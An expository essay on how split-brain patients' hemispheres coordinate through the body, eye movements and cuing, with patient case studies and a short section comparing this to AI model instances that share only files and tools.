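# How Disconnected Brain Hemispheres Coordinate Through the Body and the World, and What This Shows About AI Instances That Share Only Files and Tools

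## What the surgery cuts, what it leaves, and the terms used here

Split-brain surgery is a last-resort treatment for severe epilepsy that drugs do not control. The surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the two cerebral hemispheres, so that seizures can no longer spread through it from one side of the brain to the other. The corpus callosum is one of the forebrain commissures, cross-connections that together contain over 200 million fibres, according to Myers (1984). Researchers call people who have had the operation split-brain patients. Full operations are rare today, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by scientists who disagree about much else. The evidence comes from a small group of patients whom psychologists have tested for decades.

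For years the operation seemed to do almost nothing apart from reducing seizures. Between the late 1930s and the early 1950s, Akelaitis and coworkers examined a large series of patients and reported no disturbance of vision, touch, language or skilled movement. *Interhemispheric Visual Communication in Human Commissurotomy Subjects* (Johnson, 1980) recounts that some scientists then concluded that the corpus callosum had no important function, or only a structural one. Experiments on cats in Roger Sperry's laboratory overturned this view in the 1950s. A cat with the relevant connections cut could learn a task with one eye open and show no sign of having learned it when using the other eye. In the early 1960s, Sperry and his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga used similarly strict methods to test the patients of two Los Angeles surgeons, Joseph Bogen and Phillip Vogel, and found large deficits.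 Johnson suggests that Akelaitis had probably missed them because looser tests let information pass from one side of the body to the other, and because many of the earlier patients had kept some of their commissures.

### One flash, one hemisphere

Much of the wiring between brain and body crosses over. When a person looks at a fixed point, the left visual field, meaning everything to the left of that point, goes first to the right hemisphere, and the right visual field goes first to the left hemisphere. Touch from each hand goes mainly to the opposite hemisphere, which also controls that hand's fine movements, though both hemispheres help control the upper arm. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere alone. People with intact brains don't notice these divisions because the corpus callosum carries information from each hemisphere to the other.

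To test one hemisphere separately, an experimenter has to present a stimulus to that hemisphere alone. Covering an eye does not work, because each eye takes in both visual fields and sends signals to both hemispheres. In the cats, Sperry's group had also cut the optic chiasm, the crossing point of the optic nerves, so that each eye fed one hemisphere. Surgeons leave the chiasm intact in human patients. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study*, describe Gazzaniga's solution: the patient stares at a central point while a picture appears to one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for an eye movement to bring it into the other field. Later laboratories tightened the procedure. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, showed shapes for 0.12 seconds and used an eye-tracker to discard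 any trial in which the patient's gaze had jumped sideways by more than about 1.3 degrees. For touch, the patient wears a blindfold and handles an object with one hand. Sound reaches both hemispheres from either ear, so an experimenter may also put down a towel to keep the patient from recognizing a dropped fork by its sound.

In a classic trial, the patient stares at a dot while a picture of a spoon flashes to the left of it. When asked what the picture was, the patient says there was nothing there. The experimenter then asks for the matching object from a set hidden behind a screen, and the patient's left hand picks out a spoon. The picture reaches the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand and supports enough understanding of spoken language for the patient to follow the request. The spoken answer depends on the left hemisphere, which doesn't receive the picture because the surgery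 cut the route that would have carried it there. In a recorded demonstration that de Haan and colleagues describe, the word "Texas" flashed in the left visual field of a patient known as Joe. Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman, TJ, who insisted that she felt nothing when experimenters placed an object in her left hand. The hand was not numb, since she could use its thumb to point to the spot where they had touched one of its fingers. Across both hands, she got all 26 of these same-hand trials right. When she had to show the matching spot on the opposite hand, she got 4 of 30 right, about chance.

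Some patients in the early studies who said they had seen or felt nothing may have meant that they could not tell what it was. De Haan and colleagues note that every patient tested so far could report that something had appeared and where, anywhere in the visual field and with either hand or in words. In earlier work with two patients, Pinto and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on which visual field held the stimulus but hardly at all on whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. This finding conflicts with the spoon trial, and the disagreement is still unresolved.

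A second kind of test, in which the patient compares two things, is much less disputed. Both stimuli go to the same hemisphere in a within-field test, while each hemisphere gets one in a between-field test. Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994), in *The disconnection syndrome*, flashed pairs of digits for about 150 milliseconds and asked whether they were the same or different. Guessing would score 50%. The patient J.W. scored between 87% and 99% when both digits were in one field, depending on the field and the hand he used. With one digit on each side, he scored 48% with the right hand and 54% with the left, neither reliably different from chance. V.P. had similar results, with 97% or better within a field and 55% and 44% between fields.

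The within-field half of the test matters because of patients like D.R., the third person in that study. She too was at chance between fields, but she was also at chance when both digits appeared in her left field. Her right hemisphere could not do the task at all, so her failure between fields is not evidence about whether information crosses between the hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues count a patient as disconnected only if the patient succeeds when input and response involve one hemisphere and falls to chance when they involve two.

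### Two operations and five patients

"Split-brain" covers more than one operation. A callosotomy cuts only the corpus callosum, while a commissurotomy also cuts smaller bridges between the hemispheres. Johnson writes that in the Los Angeles patients these included the anterior commissure (a small bundle nearer the front of the brain), the hippocampal commissure and, if present, the massa intermedia (a bridge of tissue deep in the middle of the brain). Some patients had surgery that falls between the two. Both operations leave the brainstem and the other cross-connections below the cortex intact.

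Five patients recur in the literature, and their surgery differs.

| Patient | Operation | What remained, or is in doubt | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J.W. | Callosotomy in two stages, at 25 | Anterior commissure intact; scan shows the corpus callosum fully cut | Seymour and colleagues |
| V.P. | Callosotomy in two stages, at 27 | Anterior commissure intact; some callosal fibres spared at the front and back ends | Seymour and colleagues |
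| L.B. | Commissurotomy in 1965, at 13 | Two early scans showed a small filmy patch where the back of the corpus callosum had been; a later one showed a complete cut | Johnson; Seymour and colleagues |
| N.G. | Commissurotomy in 1963, at 30 | No spared fibres listed; X-rays showed a 1 cm calcification in the right cortex | Johnson |
| DDC | Removal of the whole corpus callosum and most of the anterior commissure | The rest of the anterior commissure | Pinto and colleagues |

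J.W. is the "Joe" of the cowboy hat.

A few spared fibres can greatly change the result. Bekir and colleagues tested TJ and two other patients with a full callosotomy, along with a man, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. In standard anatomy, that part serves vision, so they expected BT to match things across the visual fields but fail with touch. But he failed none of the tests. He located touches across his hands 10 times out of 10, named objects in his left hand, and correctly judged in 9 trials out of 10 whether the same number of fingers was held up on each side. The tests took place about six years after the operation, which may have given his brain time to reroute signals through the remaining fibres. Spared fibres don't guarantee this ability, since V.P. also has some in the splenium and did no better than chance when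 comparing digits across the visual fields. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be a minimum amount of surviving tissue below which this kind of recovery does not happen.

Seymour and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for complex information crossing between the hemispheres comes from L.B. and N.G., even though both had a commissurotomy, the more extensive surgery. They add that L.B. often performs more like a person with an intact brain than like other patients. Early scans leave some doubt about whether his corpus callosum was fully cut. The two patients also differ from each other. In Johnson's experiments, 12 to 15 years after their operations, L.B. could name two characters flashed at once to opposite sides but could not judge beforehand whether they were the same, while N.G. could match the pair but could not name the one on the left. Later researchers found that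 L.B. could make such comparisons. Because results vary by patient, by task and over time, a single finding is weak evidence about split-brain patients in general.

### Failure in the laboratory, ordinary conduct outside it

In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) described each hemisphere as having its own perceptions, learning and memories, apparently cut off from those of the other. Yet he also said that after six months to a year of recovery, a patient without other major brain damage would usually pass unnoticed in a first conversation or even a routine medical examination.

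Patients may not notice that they cannot compare shapes across the two visual fields. Pinto and colleagues asked DDC to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and to rate his confidence after each judgement. When the shapes were in opposite fields, he performed at chance but was highly confident on 52% of trials. When both were in one field, he did well but was highly confident on only 21%. During the session, he said the task was much easier when the shapes appeared one on each side of the centre.

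So information that fails to cross in a controlled test somehow does not need to cross in daily life, or finds another way. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which can operate together:

- Cross-cuing: one hemisphere informs the other through behaviour that the other can sense, such as a shift of gaze, a frown or a spoken guess.
- Shared body and surroundings: the eyes and head keep moving, so both hemispheres soon receive the same scene.
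- Subcortical routes: nerve pathways below the cortex, which the surgery spares, still carry some information across.
- Ipsilateral control: a hemisphere directs the arm on its own side of the body, so either hand can give the right answer without any transfer.

These explanations differ in what, if anything, passes between the hemispheres. In cross-cuing, a message passes through the outside world. When the patient looks around, nothing has to pass, because each hemisphere gets the information directly. Subcortical routes are internal connections that survive the surgery, and to the extent that they explain the patients' unity, the brain was never fully split. De Haan and colleagues could not agree on how much weight to give each mechanism. The laboratory method works largely by blocking the outside routes. The flash keeps the eyes from searching, the blindfold keeps each hemisphere from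 seeing what the other's hand is doing, and the towel muffles the sounds.

### Model instances and shared stores

A comparable arrangement now exists in software. The weights of an AI language model are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to text. A company can run many copies of one model at once, and each running copy is a model instance. All the instances have the same weights, but each has its own context, which is the text in front of it, including its instructions, its own earlier steps and whatever its tools have returned. One instance has no direct access to another's context. If one instance finds a bug in a program, the finding can reach a second instance only through a message or a shared store, which is any medium that several instances can read and write, such as a folder of files or a database. Stigmergy is coordination through traces that actions leave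 in a shared medium, without messages addressed to anyone. Biologists coined the word for termites, which build by adding material where earlier termites have left some. Instances with separate contexts can be compared to the hemispheres of a split-brain patient because both lack a direct internal link but can still produce coordinated behaviour. Instances also allow a cleaner experiment, because an engineer can close every channel between two of them except the shared store and see how much coordination survives, while no surgeon can close every remaining route between two hemispheres in a living patient.

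## Reports of patients' everyday behaviour

Joseph Bogen, one of the two Los Angeles surgeons, described his patients' everyday conduct as "social ordinariness". De Haan and colleagues write that the patients behave much like other people in social situations and report feeling unchanged by the operation, apart from some odd incidents early in recovery. Akelaitis had a similar impression in the 1940s. Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, attributes much of that impression to the left hemisphere, whose language and reasoning abilities are enough for a normal conversation.

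Zaidel, a psychologist who worked with Bogen and Vogel's patients for more than 25 years, gives a fuller description in *A View of the World from a Split-Brain Perspective*. The patients walk with a coordinated stride and tell jokes with well-timed punch lines. One woman likes to say that she is a lot smarter than her husband because she has two brains and he has only one. Patients who could cook, cycle, swim or play the piano before the operation still can, in some cases 30 years later. They reach for things with either hand.

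Zaidel also reports much that is unusual about the patients. Their memory for recent events is poor. They have trouble finding a parked car or things around the house, and they tell the same stories to the same listeners several times a year. They have lost interest in reading novels and newspapers, and they find films hard to follow. They recount a divorce or a death in the family factually and with slight bemusement, though Zaidel stresses that nobody has formally assessed their feelings. Only one patient in the group had held a job for long, and that was in a specially funded civic programme. The patients write down their appointments, and relatives look after them.

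Patients had more trouble with new skills than with old ones. They had exceptional difficulty learning tasks in which each hand must continually adjust to the other, such as drawing with an Etch A Sketch, a toy with one knob for horizontal lines and another for vertical ones. They never reached normal levels on these tasks, but had no such trouble when the hands moved in parallel or took turns. So a patient's continued ability to play the piano is weak evidence that the hemispheres can work out a new form of cooperation.

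### One body, one scene

Sperry listed several "unifying factors" that keep the two hemispheres' experience similar in daily life. Most of these depend on the body.

If a patient walks into a kitchen and looks at a point between a kettle on the left and a mug on the right, the kettle at first reaches only the right hemisphere and the mug only the left. When the patient then looks to the left of the kettle, both objects lie in the right visual field, so the left hemisphere receives both. Looking to the right of the mug does the same for the right hemisphere. Within a second or two, each hemisphere has received the whole scene, although nothing has crossed between them. Patients may also move their heads to get the same effect, according to Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*. Sperry compares the result to a doubling of experience rather than a cut down the middle.

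Eran Zaidel made it possible to test how much depends on these eye movements by mounting a small screen on a contact lens. The screen moved with the eye and blocked one visual field wherever the patient looked, so the patient could scan a set of pictures for up to half an hour while only one hemisphere received them. Sperry reports that when the right hemisphere received the pictures, patients' spoken remarks showed no knowledge of what they were, although a series of guesses and cues could sometimes lead a patient to the answer. Having plenty of time to look is therefore not enough, and eye movements help in ordinary life because they bring each object into both visual fields.

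Both hemispheres receive what other people say and the patient's own voice without such help. To confine a sound to one hemisphere, experimenters have to play competing sounds into the two ears.

*Spheres of Influence* explains that the hemispheres share a brainstem, through which both automatically receive much of the same information about where the body is in space. If one hemisphere starts a turn towards the door, the other soon receives signals about the turn from the muscles and joints, and then from the eyes. Touch on the face also reaches both hemispheres, but detailed touch from the fingers does not.

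Finally, the two hemispheres share one body, so they go everywhere together. Whichever hemisphere starts the walk to the kitchen, both end up there, among the same people and able to hear the same conversation. They shared a life before the operation, and over the years after it they have nearly the same experiences.

A similar history should lead to similar preferences, and one experiment with the contact lens suggests that it does. L.B., then 21, used gestures to judge pictures that only his right hemisphere received. He gave a thumbs-up to Churchill and the television host Johnny Carson, and a thumbs-down to Hitler and Castro. For Nixon, before the Watergate scandal, he hesitated and then held his thumb level. Sperry found that such gestures agreed with the same patients' spoken judgements when the left hemisphere received the pictures. If both hemispheres receive the same scene and tend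 towards the same choice, they can coordinate without exchanging messages. The evidence for shared preferences is thin, however, because Sperry had fitted only L.B. and N.G. with the lens, and most reports of complex information crossing between the hemispheres come from these two patients.

A simpler possibility is that daily life involves little coordination because the left hemisphere controls nearly everything. Zaidel gives some support for this, pointing out that the left hemisphere produces all of the patients' conversation, while abilities that normally depend on the right, such as finding one's way, are poor. But she also cites a test in which patients carried out spoken commands with each hand in turn and had some difficulty with the left hand only. She argues that they would have had no difficulty if the left hemisphere were controlling both hands. However, the left hemisphere has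 weaker control over the left hand than over the right, and that alone could explain the result. Sperry reports more persuasive evidence from a test of visual ability, in which patients who could look freely scored higher than they did with either hemisphere alone. So the right hemisphere contributes something, at least in that task, but how much it contributes to everyday tasks such as making breakfast is unknown.

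### Conflict between the hands

The two hemispheres can see the same scene and still disagree about what to do. In the first months after surgery, some of Zaidel's patients complained that their left hand turned off a tap that the right hand had just turned on, or took a cigarette out of their mouth while they were smoking. BrainFacts' *Splitting the Human Brain In Two* mentions a man who had trouble with his shirt because one hand unbuttoned what the other had buttoned.

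Akelaitis, who had found so few deficits in his patients, described such conflicts in 1944 and named them diagonistic dyspraxia. Mark's review *Alien Hand* (2025) recounts two of Akelaitis's cases. One patient, trying to buy bread, kept picking it up and putting it down again. Another felt compelled to contradict everything her mother said. The conflict can also affect the whole body. *Hemispheric disparity theory* describes patients who repeatedly dressed and undressed, or who stood still although they intended to walk forward. Having a single trunk limits a patient to one destination at a time but doesn't ensure that they start walking.

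Most researchers now use the broader term "alien hand" for movements that look purposeful but that the patient did not intend. Good figures on its frequency are scarce. In one series of 15 callosotomy patients that Mark cites, three had a persisting alien hand. All three were left-handed, used both hemispheres for language, and had the alien hand on the left. The series counted lasting cases, so it does not show how many patients have an alien hand for a few weeks and then recover. The rate was lower in a study of stroke patients. Over 11 years, doctors at one centre found alien hand in 5 of 157 patients (about 3%) whose stroke had damaged the corpus callosum.

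After a stroke or another sudden injury, the problem tends to appear within days or weeks and usually clears up in under a year. After split-brain surgery, Zaidel places most complaints in the first few months, with milder conflict lasting several years in some patients. *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* describes one recovery in detail, though the cause was a burst aneurysm, not an operation. MS lost the middle part of her corpus callosum at 48 but kept both ends. In the following months, when she tried to open her wardrobe with one hand, the other hand would shut it. Two and a half years after the bleed, these conflicts had mostly gone, though they occasionally returned when she was under stress.

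According to *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis*, patients whose damage is confined to the corpus callosum mostly have conflict between the hands, while damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe typically leads to a hand that grasps and gropes at whatever is near, or compulsively uses tools. The conflicts after split-brain surgery are therefore consistent with the cut. But the cut cannot be the whole cause, because 12 of the 15 patients in Mark's series had no lasting alien hand, and people born without a corpus callosum almost never have one. Recent scans of people with alien hand also show changes in the brain's wiring well beyond the injury visible on an ordinary scan. The patient MS had traces of the bleed in a nearby fibre bundle on both sides.

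Some researchers explain the tap incident as two independent systems competing for one body, one trying to keep the water on and the other trying to turn it off. Mark suggests that it may be closer to a reflex, in which the right hemisphere reacts impulsively to a movement that the left one has started. In several published cases, the left hand carried out a request meant for the right hand before the right hand could move. If Mark is correct, a hand can turn off a tap without any plan to stop the water, and the conflict is better evidence of missing inhibition than of opposed goals.

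Researchers also disagree about why the conflict fades. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients may learn to use whatever routes remain, including signals one hemisphere gives the other through behaviour. Mark thinks a slow reorganization of the brain may explain both the delayed onset and the recovery. The case reports can't settle this because they record that the conflict stopped but not what the patient had begun to do differently.

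### What patients' own accounts are worth

A patient who reports feeling unchanged is probably sincere, but the report depends on the left hemisphere, and an experiment from the late 1970s gives reason to distrust such reports. Gazzaniga, who ran the experiment with Joseph LeDoux, describes it in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

Experimenters showed a picture of a bird's foot to a split-brain patient's left hemisphere and a picture of a snowstorm to the right hemisphere. When asked to point to related pictures on the table, the patient pointed to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The experimenters then asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The actual reason was the snowstorm, but the left hemisphere had no information about it. The patient answered at once that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga and LeDoux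 named the left hemisphere's capacity for producing such explanations "the interpreter".

The answer was wrong, but it came as readily as a true one would have. If the left hemisphere can supply a reason for actions that began in the right, a patient may feel like the author of all of them. The patient could then say "I feel like one person" with either one stream of experience or two, and since the statement is likely in both cases, it does little to show which is true. DDC was also highly confident in comparisons that he got right only at chance level, which suggests that patients can lack information without sensing that it is missing.

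Still, the interpreter does not always produce an explanation. Sperry notes that patients sometimes remark, "Now, why did I do that?" while the right hemisphere is directing a task, and Joe had no explanation for his cowboy hat. Zaidel never noticed patients inventing facts in ordinary conversation, only in tests that restricted the stimulus to the right hemisphere. Perhaps the left hemisphere rarely lacks the relevant information in daily life, because it has already received it through the eyes. Or perhaps nobody could catch the inventions, because a dinner guest, unlike an experimenter who knows about the snowstorm, usually has no way of knowing what prompted a gesture.

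Patients also complain openly when a hand misbehaves, and some said the left hand had a mind of its own. Since they don't gloss over every sign of division, the conflict has probably eased when the complaints stop. Patients' reports are fairly good evidence about trouble they can see, such as a hand on a tap, but much worse evidence about anything in the right hemisphere that never leads to visible action. Zaidel concedes that nobody knows how often, if ever, an intention forms there that the patient cannot carry out.

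Outside observers could fill some of this gap, but de Haan and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically observed the patients' behaviour outside experiments in great detail. Zaidel describes her own remarks on humour and facial expression as informal observations. A patient at home, with familiar routines and relatives on hand, may seldom need to transfer information quickly between hemispheres, and if the patient drops a jar, it looks like ordinary clumsiness. Existing reports therefore do not show how often coordination fails, or how it works when it succeeds. A patient who passes a cup smoothly from one hand to the other may have looked at it, felt the arms move, or relied on a surviving nerve pathway. A better study would film patients at home, record where they look and what each hand does, and compare them with people who have similar epilepsy but have not had the operation.

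## Experiments in which one hemisphere signals to the other

To detect one hemisphere signalling to the other, an experimenter needs a task in which one hemisphere receives the information and the other has to act on it. *Cross-Cuing Mechanisms and Ipsilateral Eye-Hand Control in Split-Brain Monkeys* (Gazzaniga, 1969) describes such a task. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, two smaller commissures and the optic chiasm in four of the monkeys, so each eye fed only the hemisphere on its own side, as in Sperry's cats. When one of these monkeys looked with only the right eye and reached with the right hand, the right hemisphere received the image but the left hemisphere controlled the hand. When it reached with the left hand instead, the right hemisphere both received the image and controlled the hand.

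In three control monkeys, both hemispheres could still receive the scene by at least one route. One monkey had not had surgery, one still had its optic chiasm, and one still had most of its corpus callosum.

Each monkey faced a row of ten levers that stretched from 38 degrees left of centre to 38 degrees right. It pressed a separate lever to start a trial, then one of the ten lit up at random, and pressing it earned grape juice. Solid dividers stood between the levers, so the monkey had to get a finger into a narrow gap. A light aluminium cap, bolted to the skull, connected the head to a ball-and-socket joint from a camera mount. The monkey could turn its head freely when the joint was loose, but had to look around with its eyes alone when the joint was tight.

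The split-brain monkeys had the most trouble when the open eye and the hand were on the same side. Cutting the optic chiasm had left each eye able to see only half of the scene. With the head free, the monkeys still did fairly well for levers in that half. Video recordings showed them scanning the panel until the lit lever came into view, then holding their gaze on it while they reached. When Gazzaniga locked the head, their accuracy fell sharply on both sides of the panel, and they responded more slowly and became agitated. He gives no percentages, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unknown.

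His explanation for the drop is that the hemisphere that cannot see the lever uses the turn of the head to locate it. Suppose the right eye is open and the right hand is reaching. The right hemisphere receives the image of the lit lever and turns the eyes, head and neck towards it. Both hemispheres receive signals about the neck's position, so the left hemisphere can send the right arm in the direction the head is pointing, even though it receives no image of the lever. Locking the head removes most of that information.

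If the main rival explanation, ipsilateral control, were correct, locking the head should make little difference, because the seeing hemisphere would still have the lever in view. The discomfort of restraint cannot easily account for the drop either. The control monkeys did well with their heads locked, and so did the split-brain monkeys when one hemisphere both saw and reached, at least for levers in the half of the scene they could see. Gazzaniga also tested each pairing with the head free first, so practice should have favoured the locked condition. The sample was only four agitated animals, but the results match what his explanation predicts.

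The monkeys regained some of the lost accuracy with practice. They could still move their eyes when they could not turn their heads, and Gazzaniga inferred that the unseeing hemisphere had begun to use eye position instead. He did not check this by immobilizing the monkeys' eyes, which would have been difficult, but he cites a nearly identical experiment in which human patients responded very poorly when they could move neither their heads nor their eyes.

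The fingers stayed clumsy whenever one hemisphere saw the lever and the other controlled the reach. The arm went to roughly the right place, but the hand then groped about with its fingers spread, as if in the dark. When a single hemisphere did both, the hand struck the lever crisply. A turn of the head gives a direction but no information about the gap between two dividers or which finger to put there.

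The seeing hemisphere need not have been sending a message on purpose in this experiment. Monkeys turn towards things they want to look at, and these monkeys would presumably have turned towards the lever even without a second hemisphere to use the movement. The human cases look more like an exchange.

### Frowns and a pointing hand

Gazzaniga described the best-known of these experiments in *The Split Brain in Man* (Scientific American, 1967). The experimenter flashed a red or green light in the patient's left visual field and asked which colour it was. The left hemisphere had not seen the colour, so the spoken answer was a guess and was right about half the time. After a few trials, scores improved whenever the experimenter allowed a second guess. If the first guess was wrong, the patient would frown, shake their head and switch to the other colour.

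In Gazzaniga's interpretation, the right hemisphere saw the light and heard the spoken guess. If the guess was wrong, it frowned and shook the head. The left hemisphere felt these movements and corrected the answer. With only two colours, one sign of an error is enough to identify the right answer. If only first answers counted, the patient would score at chance. An experimenter who invited a second guess only after mistakes would reveal as much as the frown.

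MacKay and MacKay (1982), in *Explicit dialogue between left and right half-systems of split brains*, turned this kind of correction into a formal game. According to de Haan and colleagues, the MacKays flashed a digit in J.W.'s left visual field and trained him to play a version of twenty questions between his hemispheres. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up for a higher number or down for a lower one, until he said the right digit.

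The game may be an exchange between the two hemispheres, with one speaking and the other signaling through the left hand. De Haan and colleagues point out another possibility, that J.W. knew the digit all along but had trouble saying it, and guessing helped him find the word, much as running through the alphabet can help a person recall a name. Both accounts predict that he would reach the right answer, so his success doesn't show which is correct. An experimenter could try to distinguish them by hiding the left hand and limiting its signals to small finger movements, which the left hemisphere would neither see nor feel in any detail. J.W.'s guesses should then stop approaching the digit if they depended on those signals, but should still reach it if he already knew it.

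### How much a cue can carry

Cues like these can carry only a limited amount of information. Identifying one item among N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of two colours therefore takes one bit, and identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

A guesser who is told "higher", "lower" or "correct" after each guess can find any of the ten digits in at most four guesses. Suppose the digit is 6 and the first guess is 4. The reply "higher" leaves 5 to 9. The next guess is 7, and "lower" leaves 5 and 6. The third guess is 5, "higher" leaves only 6, and the fourth guess is correct. In general, k guesses are enough for up to 2ᵏ − 1 items, which is seven items for three guesses and fifteen for four.

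A frown is less informative because it shows that a guess is wrong without giving any direction. The patient then has to try the N possibilities one at a time, which takes (N + 1)/2 guesses on average.

| Possible items | Bits needed | Most guesses needed with "higher" or "lower" | Average guesses with only "right" or "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 260 | 8.0 | 9 | 130.5 |
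| 10,000 | 13.3 | 14 | about 5,000 |

Fourteen guesses are enough to find a word in a vocabulary of 10,000 if one hemisphere can signal "higher" or "lower" after each guess, but this works only if both hemispheres use the same ordering. Digits have a familiar order, and words can be ordered alphabetically, but Myers (1984), in *Cognitive Transfer from Right to Left Hemisphere*, found that the right hemispheres of L.B. and N.G. could not pick out the picture whose name began with a given letter. They could support yes-or-no answers about what an object was for or what it looked like, so a patient could find a word by asking "is it alive?" and then a dozen or so further questions. This would be slow, and an experimenter would probably notice, so it is very hard to name something quickly from an open vocabulary by cuing.

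Some cues carry more than one bit at a time. A head turn can end in many positions, and in the monkey experiment a single turn could in principle pick out one lever from ten. The timing of a cue can also carry information. In 1971, Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard studied how L.B. named digits flashed in his left visual field. *The Emergence of the Capacity to Name Left Visual Field Stimuli* (Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues, 1995) reports that L.B. took longer to name higher numbers, which suggested that he was silently counting up. Myers describes the strategy as rehearsing the likely answers until one "sticks out". If so, the right hemisphere only has to signal "stop", and the timing of that signal identifies the digit.

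These cases suggest how to detect cueing when nobody sees a frown. Cued answers should be slow, because one hemisphere has to produce a movement and the other has to sense it before the patient can reply. They should be more accurate when the list of possible answers is short and the patient knows it beforehand. Cueing should fail for an item that isn't on the list, since the left hemisphere will never propose it. Performance should improve with practice, as it did for the monkeys and in the red-or-green test, and drop sharply when the experimenter blocks the cue.

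Most of these signs are not specific to cuing, though. If a surviving nerve pathway gave the left hemisphere a vague impression of the stimulus, the patient would also need time to work out the answer and would do better with a short list. Blocking the cue is the most informative test, but experimenters can only block cues they have thought of. De Haan and colleagues note that eye or facial muscle movements too small for an observer to see could carry information.

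### Naming in the early patients

These signs can be tested on patients who name things flashed in their left visual field. Baynes and colleagues recount a 1968 report in which L.B. named six of eight such items, but he answered about 20 seconds after displays lasting at least 5 seconds. That gave him plenty of time to guess silently. The equipment may also have failed to keep the items out of his right visual field.

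Johnson later ran a stricter version with L.B., N.G. and two other Los Angeles patients, A.A. and R.Y., showing letters and digits for no more than 0.15 seconds. According to a summary by Baynes and colleagues, the patients generally took 1.5 to 2 times as long to name items on the left as on the right. When naming one of seven digits, L.B. was right 92% of the time on both sides, but took 1.32 seconds on the left and 0.65 on the right. People with intact brains took about 0.57 seconds on either side. N.G. could name a digit on the left when there were only two possibilities. With seven, she scored 13%, close to the 14% expected from guessing.

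Slow answers and a dependence on short lists are both consistent with cuing, but Johnson concluded that the right hemisphere was probably producing the words itself. The experimenters had kept the patients' hands and feet apart, and the flashes were too short for useful eye movements. If the patients were counting, reply times should have risen with the size of the digit, but they did not. N.G. could tell two digits apart but was at chance with two letters, although a one-bit signal should have worked equally well for both.

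Johnson also thought that seven or eight options were too many for a simple cue. That argument is weaker, since seven digits need at most three guesses if the replies are "higher" and "lower". L.B.'s speed is a more serious problem for the cueing explanation. He took only about 0.7 seconds longer in the left visual field than in the right, which would leave less than a quarter of a second for each of three silent guesses and the movement that answered it. With digits, his left-field answers slowed from 0.93 to 1.32 seconds when the options increased from two to seven, as expected if he were searching. But with letters he took about 1.83 seconds whether there were two options or eight, which doesn't fit a search.

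The hardest result to explain by cuing is that the same patients were as fast on the left as on the right when they only had to sort the digits into two groups, for example by calling each one odd or even. L.B. took 0.92 seconds on the left and 0.88 on the right, and made no mistakes on the left. A cue should work best for this task because the choice takes only one bit, but cuing should still have taken some time. Johnson proposed that a simple binary signal crossed quickly inside the brain. If so, these patients had an internal route for at least some information, and their slow naming needs a separate explanation.

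The two patients responded differently to items outside the expected list. N.G. kept giving the usual names and showed no sign of noticing anything odd. L.B. named the unexpected items correctly, with evident surprise. In a colour test where he had been told to expect red, blue or green, he twice identified a yellow patch, after 4.8 and 6.9 seconds, compared with his normal time of about 1.3 seconds. A code agreed in advance for three colours could not have produced "yellow", but the delay is what one would expect if he ran through the announced colours, found that none fitted, and then widened the search. On another trial, Johnson saw him draw an unexpected item with his right hand before he named it, and the drawing could have been a cue.

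Myers directly tested whether knowing the list of possible answers mattered. L.B. saw eight line drawings in his left visual field, three times each. When he knew only that they showed common objects, he named none of them. After he had seen the drawings in full view and learned their names, he answered correctly on all 24 trials. N.G., who also knew the options, named 83% of digits correctly when there were two options and 42% when there were eight.

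When there were two possible items, N.G. also sometimes gave long runs of reversed answers, calling each item by the other's name. Her left hemisphere was evidently receiving a signal that distinguished the two items but did not identify either. An arbitrary signal with two values would produce these runs if her left hemisphere had matched each value to the wrong item. It is hard to see why a right hemisphere that could recognize the items and name them aloud would make the same mistake for a whole series of trials.

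Further evidence about which hemisphere was speaking came from a task in which patients had to say a word that rhymed with the digit instead of naming it. L.B. succeeded on 22 of 24 trials with eight possible digits, and N.G. on 18 of 24 with two. Earlier tests had shown that these patients' right hemispheres could not recognize rhymes, so the left hemisphere was probably supplying the words. The result counts against Johnson's conclusion, at least for these two patients, but does not show how the information got from one hemisphere to the other.

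Myers favours a route below the cortex that carries a partial impression of the stimulus, because the tests found no sign of outside cuing. But the procedure excluded and repeated any trial with an unusual movement of the hands, eyes or face, or with extra delay before the answer, and cuing was most likely on those trials. The remaining results suggest that L.B. and N.G. did not need visible cues, but cannot show how often they would have used them if left alone.

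### J.W. learns to name pictures

J.W. had his surgery in 1979, and for about eleven years he could name things in his left visual field only when they came from very short lists. In 1990, researchers checking new equipment noticed him naming pictures there. Baynes and colleagues investigated how he did it. They used an eye-tracker with moving mirrors that shifted the picture whenever his eye moved, so it stayed in the left visual field however long he looked. He held a bar between his teeth to limit silent mouthing.

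He named about a quarter of the pictures shown in his left visual field: 21% of 28 colour photographs of people and objects from the laboratory, 26% of 100 line drawings shown for 5 seconds, and 25% of 75 drawings shown for 0.15 seconds. In his right visual field, he named 96% of the drawings. When pictures appeared on the left, he most often said that he didn't know or hadn't seen anything.

He did much better with digits, and the signs of cuing are strong here. When the only digits were 1 and 2, he named 96% correctly on the left. His score there fell as the list grew, to 82% with four digits and 58% with eight, but he was almost perfect on the right with every list. In 1987 he had scored only about 50% on the left with four digits, so he had improved over the years, as would be expected with practice.

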